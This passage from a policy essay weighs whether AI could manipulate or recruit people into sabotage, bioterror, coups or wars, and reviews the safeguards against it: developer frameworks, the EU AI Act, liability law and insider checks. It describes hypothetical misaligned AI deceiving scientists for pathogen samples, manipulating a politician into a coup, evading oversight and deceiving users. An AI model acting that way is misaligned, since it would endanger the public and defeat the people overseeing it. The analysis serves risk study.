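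Aum lacked more than a plan, so AI advice might leave each group with a low chance of success. It could still raise the total risk by encouraging more groups to try, as Sandbrink points out. If each attempt independently had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, ten attempts would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing at least one, and a hundred would have nearly a 10 per cent chance. However, groups that want mass death and have the means to attempt it are very rare. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Rosenau knew of only one that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents.

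### One person with access

An insider may already have everything Aum failed to obtain. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, and that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

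If the FBI was right, one man succeeded with anthrax where a cult with 10,000 members had failed, because his job already gave him access to a dangerous strain and the skills to handle it. The sender may also have been holding back, since some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so each victim had to come into contact with the contents of a letter. An insider who released a contagious disease would not have that limit, and would be the clearest example of a single person causing a catastrophe.

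There is no evidence that anyone recruited Ivins, and recruiting someone like him would be hard. Perhaps a few thousand people have the skill and the access. If a handler approached many of them, at least one would almost certainly report it, so the handler would have to choose carefully and take time, much as intelligence officers do.

Deceiving people might be easier than recruiting them. Sandbrink mentions that AI could manipulate or coerce scientists into sharing samples or expertise. A scientist who thought they were helping a colleague could do so without wishing any harm, though laboratories have rules about who may receive such samples.

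A two-person rule stops anyone from being alone with something extremely dangerous. Both people must have permission to be there and know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The US military uses such rules for nuclear weapons, and no officer can launch a land-based missile alone. If a handler has a one in a hundred chance of winning over any particular officer, and the chances are independent, the chance of winning over both members of a pair is one in ten thousand. An officer who refuses can also report the other. In a laboratory, however, the rule exposes a second person to the pathogen.

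The rule works less well against deception, because the same forged order can fool both people. Nuclear forces therefore use codes to check that an order is genuine. The rule also does not apply to an American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The president would normally hear first from military commanders, who have their own information about whether an attack is under way.

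### Misleading a government

Leaders have made major decisions partly on the basis of lies. In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi engineer, sought asylum in Germany and told its foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States publicly cited his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003, although the CIA had not interviewed him before the war. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

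Alwan needed no recruits, and the war his lie helped cause killed well over 100,000 people. But many American officials already wanted to remove Saddam, and would probably have found other reasons to do so without him. His lie worked on people who wanted to believe it, and recruiters also tend to succeed with such people. An AI trying to start a war between two governments that both wanted peace would have a much harder job, especially if each had several independent sources of information.

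### Seizing power

Carrying out a coup takes far more people than spreading a lie. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Plotters don't have to convert every soldier, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so that they don't end up fighting one another. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, often by taking over a broadcasting station. For the same reason, a coup can fail if officers come to expect the government to win. In February 1981, when Spanish officers held the parliament at gunpoint, the king appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution,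 and the coup soon failed.

Convincing forgeries could matter a great deal in those few hours. An AI might fake an announcement from a general, or flood officers with messages saying that other units had changed sides. But the government could broadcast too, and officers could ring colleagues they knew to check. Forged messages might tip an evenly balanced coup, but someone would still need to have armed forces on the street.

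The 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if plotters didn't need soldiers or officials at all. It focuses on misuse of AI by humans, as Davidson discusses in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always relied on others to fight, run the government and keep the economy going, and those others can refuse. If AI systems and robots did this work, a very small group might be able to take over without anyone else's support.

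The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or company might openly order AI systems to be loyal to them personally. Someone might secretly build such loyalty into systems that others then trust with weapons or government work. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy and hacking. None of these requires persuading many people to join a coup.

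Manipulation could then be a temporary route to power, useful only until machines can do the work of soldiers and officials. But humans would first have to give machines those jobs. A plotter with a secretly loyal AI would have to convince generals that the AI was safe, and perhaps mislead its inspectors. That requires deceiving a few dozen people instead of thousands, and most of them could be acting in good faith. Manipulation might therefore matter most just before machines take over those jobs.

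A human who tried this could also lose control of the result. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned AI might therefore have good reason to encourage an ambitious politician. It would need to manipulate only one person, who would already want the plan to succeed.

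### How many people does each route need?

The numbers of people and lengths of time in the table are rough estimates based on the cases above, except for the death figures.

| Route | People who must act | Skill or access | Time | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired strangers | A few per attack, probably hundreds for a national disaster | Little of either | Days per job, but all close together | Russian sabotage in Europe, with no mass casualties |
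| Committed group | About a dozen, plus unwitting helpers | Scientific skill, money and dangerous material | Years | Aum Shinrikyo, with 20 killed by sarin |
| Insider | One, or two under a two-person rule | A great deal of both | Years to gain access, days or weeks to misuse it | Anthrax letters, with 5 killed |
| Misled leader | One, plus the people who carry out the order | Authority to start a war | Minutes to years | Alwan's lie, one of many causes of the Iraq war |
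| Coup | Hundreds or thousands who help or stand aside | Weapons and authority | Hours or days | Many overthrown governments |
| Propaganda for mass killing | Many thousands | Organised armed groups | Months | Rwanda, where radio accounted for about a tenth of participation |

Manipulation has caused mass death or brought down governments only by working through existing armies, militias or governments. Where a handler had to build the means of killing from nothing, even years of work led to comparatively few deaths. The main possible exception is an attack by an insider with access to a contagious pathogen, though no such attack has happened.

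### Manipulation as a supporting step

Manipulation may be more dangerous as a small part of a plan than as the whole of it. Sandbrink notes that disinformation could hinder the response to an outbreak, whoever had started it. If infections double every three days, an official who waits nine days for more evidence will face eight times as many. A loyal, competent official might still wait, because waiting for another test result is often reasonable. Even without being tricked, the Japanese police left Aum's samples untested, which gave the cult about two more years.

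A supporting step like this needs only one or two people, and they don't have to do anything that feels like a crime. It also avoids relying on paid strangers, who may not turn up or may go to the police. But a delay causes a catastrophe only if something else could already cause one. Someone who had released a contagious disease would be extremely dangerous whether or not an AI confused the health ministry.

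The main argument against worrying about manipulation in particular is still that hacking or robots may be easier ways to do the same thing. These alternatives have their own difficulties, as GovAI's estimate for the power grid shows, but they improve as AI gets better at technical work, while people may not become much easier to persuade. Manipulation will probably stay useful longest where a particular person has to provide something, such as a sample from a locked freezer or a signature on an order.

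## What safeguards exist, and do they address this risk?

A plan to manipulate people into causing harm can fail at several points. The AI might refuse because its developer trained it to, a bank might block a payment, or the person the AI contacts might call the police. The table shows which of the three routes to catastrophe each kind of safeguard could block. The entries are judgements about what each safeguard covers, not how well it works.

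| Safeguard | Hired or deceived strangers | Insiders | The public and its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests of how well a model manipulates | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Training models to refuse, and closing accounts | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | If tricked, but probably not if simply paid | Same | If significant harm is likely |
| EU code of practice | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
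| Criminal law | If someone knew enough | If someone knew enough | Rarely |
| Public warnings and reporting lines | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Checks by marketplaces and payment firms | Yes | Partly | No |
| Insider-threat programmes | No | Yes | No |
| Confirming orders in person | Hardly | Yes, against forged orders | Leaders only |

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Several AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its list in September 2025. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, the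 company would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, because it expects the harm to build up slowly and societies to be able to defend themselves. That is reasonable for propaganda, whose effects often fade, but a forged order to an insider could cause harm within minutes.

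The threshold also covers only misuse. The framework's test for misalignment is whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. These abilities would help an AI hide a plot, but getting people to join one takes a different ability.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes testing the model against the manipulation threshold, in an early part of the research that Akbulut and colleagues later expanded. The method was similar, with 610 participants, and the AI again had more influence than the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not measurably better at changing beliefs or behaviour. The company concluded that the model was not near the level that would trigger an alert.

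The report doesn't explain how large an effect on petitions or donations would have triggered an alert, so outsiders can't easily check its conclusion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, similarly criticises the whole framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. Even a well-chosen alert level would not cover recruitment by job advert, which requires little skill at persuasion.

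Testing has continued with newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 15 pages to manipulation and includes tests by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

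### Does the model refuse?

A model's skill at manipulation matters less if the model refuses to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training).

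In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro would argue for almost anything, even though Google DeepMind's framework had a formal threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's models refused such requests, although OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its framework. One likely reason for Gemini 3 Pro's behavior is that Google DeepMind's framework requires special safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the one for manipulation. Google has since released several newer models, which may behave differently.

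Refusals work best when a request is obviously harmful, but recruitment mostly involves requests that look harmless, such as translating a friendly message or summarising someone's online posts. Claude refused some of what the operator in Syria asked for, but helped with most of the steps towards recruiting informants.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behaviour. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The new version covers a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models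 behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had founded a group to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune that stopping was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments.

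OpenAI's criteria fit much of the evidence on propaganda, since even the most persuasive chatbots lose most of their effect within months. But slow persuasion can lead to something irreversible, such as a war. The criteria also leave a gap between categories. OpenAI tracks whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model would need no skill in biology to persuade a scientist to hand over a sample.

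Some testing for related behaviour continued after the category was dropped. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its high levels of deception. Tests for deception look for a model that deceives its own users, so they are more relevant to a misaligned AI than to misuse.

Anthropic took a position between the other two. Its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of the company's commitments, on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough yet. The company also relies on finding and closing accounts that break its rules. Its 2026 misuse report is good evidence that this exposes real operations, including two that tried to recruit people. But detection usually comes after the AI has done some of the work, and an operator who loses an account can switch to a model that runs on their own computer.

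### Article 5 and "significant harm"

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done, and if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A second ban, with the same harm condition, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

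An AI that tricked a courier into carrying a bomb would meet the harm condition, because harm to other people counts. An agent that offered someone €300 to photograph a bridge probably would not break the ban, since an ordinary offer of money doesn't impair anyone's judgement, but it might if it had picked the person because they were desperate for money. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop an intelligence service from building its own AI recruiter.

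Without the harm condition, the ban could cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. But developers struggle to test for significant harm before they release a model. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to volunteers, but developers can reliably observe a model's behavior in advance. They would therefore count manipulative attempts as well as results. They also warn that minor harm to individuals can add up to major harm to a society, which regulators could miss if they apply a rule to each case separately. The politician who loses one honest adviser after another is an example.

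### The EU code and the International AI Safety Report

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. Every signatory must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

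The code describes the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This description covers propaganda and the misleading of leaders well, but it covers recruitment badly, because a recruit may be a single laboratory technician, who is not usually considered a high-stakes decision-maker. A developer could therefore follow the code carefully and never test whether its model can recruit a saboteur.

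The International AI Safety Report 2026, which gives governments non-binding advice, concludes that in experiments, AI-written content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs. It says real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not widespread, and that this may change as models improve. The conclusion about effectiveness already looks cautious, since AI has now outperformed elite debaters, but the description of real-world use still fits the known cases.

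### Who is guilty when an AI hires someone?

English law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. In a case that Krook describes, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who knew nothing about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and whoever used the agent is guilty of the crime.

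If an AI hires the innocent agent, there may be nobody to convict. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may have known nothing about it. The AI is not a legal person, so no court can convict it.

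The gap is much smaller in cases of misuse. A user who tells an agent to organise a robbery is guilty even if the agent and its workers do everything else, and the chat logs may prove it. Workers who suspect a crime and choose not to ask may be guilty too. But investigators first have to link the separate tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes how an agent could track someone's daily routine by paying several strangers to report one ordinary fact each. None of them would know enough to be guilty or to warn anyone.

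Krook asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the answers concern the AI, which current law could never hold liable. The gap is most serious when an agent goes beyond its instructions or nobody can identify its user.

To close the gap, Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be guilty without intending harm. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would become a crime. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, much as chemical manufacturers can be for pollution. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as they can in Australia, so prosecutors would not have to find one guilty executive.

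Krook acknowledges that a ban on bypassing safeguards could punish researchers who do it to find weaknesses. Strict liability for workers could also convict the deceived people whom the innocent agent principle protects. The case for holding developers strictly liable is stronger because, although they can't prevent every jailbreak, they decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a model. Even so, the threat of prosecution can only make people more careful beforehand. Prison wouldn't deter a misaligned AI, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

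### Warning the people a recruiter might approach

Public warnings have an advantage over safeguards built into AI models because they work the same way whether the handler is a person or a machine. Ukraine's campaign teaches people to recognise a recruiter's request. The SSU illustrates four common approaches and warns that recruiters may use dating sites or pose as employers, volunteers or police officers. People can report suspicious offers by telephone or through the chatbot.

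The SSU gives no measure of the campaign's effect. It says the authorities prevented 84 attacks in 2026, but not how many depended on reports from the public. The roughly 18,000 reports to the chatbot show that many people know about it, though the number would also rise if Russia contacted more people. The best evidence is the student who reported a recruiter a few days after officers visited her school. A better test would compare recruitment in districts that officers had visited with recruitment in similar districts they had not yet reached.

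German security agencies ran a social media campaign in 2025 that warned people against becoming "disposable agents". The campaign faces a harder problem than Ukraine's does, because people in a country at peace have less reason to suspect that a small paid job could be sabotage. Many of the people who carried out attacks in Europe had also travelled there for the job, so a German-language campaign might never have reached them.

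### Marketplaces and payment firms

A website that lets AI agents hire people could check the jobs before anyone accepts them. In the researchers' own test, seven simple rules flagged most of the abusive listings on RentAHuman, but the test doesn't show that the site has stopped any.

The site can screen its users. JURIST's contributor, a lawyer who signed up from Iran, learned during registration that paid jobs were not available there. The filter applied to everyone in the country, whatever work they wanted to do. Checking jobs would take more effort than checking users' countries. Each task in a well-designed plot might look innocent, so a site would have to compare many jobs from the same source. An agent could respond by spreading the jobs across several accounts or sites.

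Payment firms can see transactions across those sites. JURIST's contributor found that RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which leave records and usually require someone to prove their identity. Payment records have already helped investigators. In one case, analysts traced money for three saboteurs to one account, but only after they had taken the job. A payment of a few hundred euros doesn't look suspicious by itself. Payment checks would probably hinder a misaligned AI more than a state, because the AI would first have to get an account in someone else's name.

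### Protecting insiders and important orders

Since 2011, the United States has required government agencies with classified computer networks to run insider-threat programmes, which monitor how staff use the networks and encourage colleagues to report worrying behaviour. Surveillance has stopped some leaks, including that of seven documents that Michael Schena photographed at the State Department but never managed to send. Reporting by colleagues is less reliable. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted secret documents online in 2022 and 2023, and an air force investigation found that several people in the unit had known about his suspicious behaviour without fully reporting it.

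Staff screening at laboratories has a similar weakness. A panel that reviewed Bruce Ivins's psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that they should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must now assess their staff's suitability before they get access and while they have it. These assessments might identify someone who is angry or in debt, but a contented scientist who thought they were helping a colleague would pass.

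Checking the request itself works better against that kind of deception. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. A video call with faked senior colleagues removed the doubt, and the employee transferred about $25 million. The fraud came to light when the employee contacted head office. That July, someone imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive phoned a manager at the company. The manager asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

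These two cases are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a check has to use something the impostor doesn't control, such as a meeting in person or a call to a number the employee already has. Two-person rules add a further check if both people confirm the order separately. All of this takes time, and a president may have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. Confirmation also can't expose a lie that the sender believes. If an AI has misled a general into warning of an attack, meeting the general in person will only confirm that the warning is sincere.
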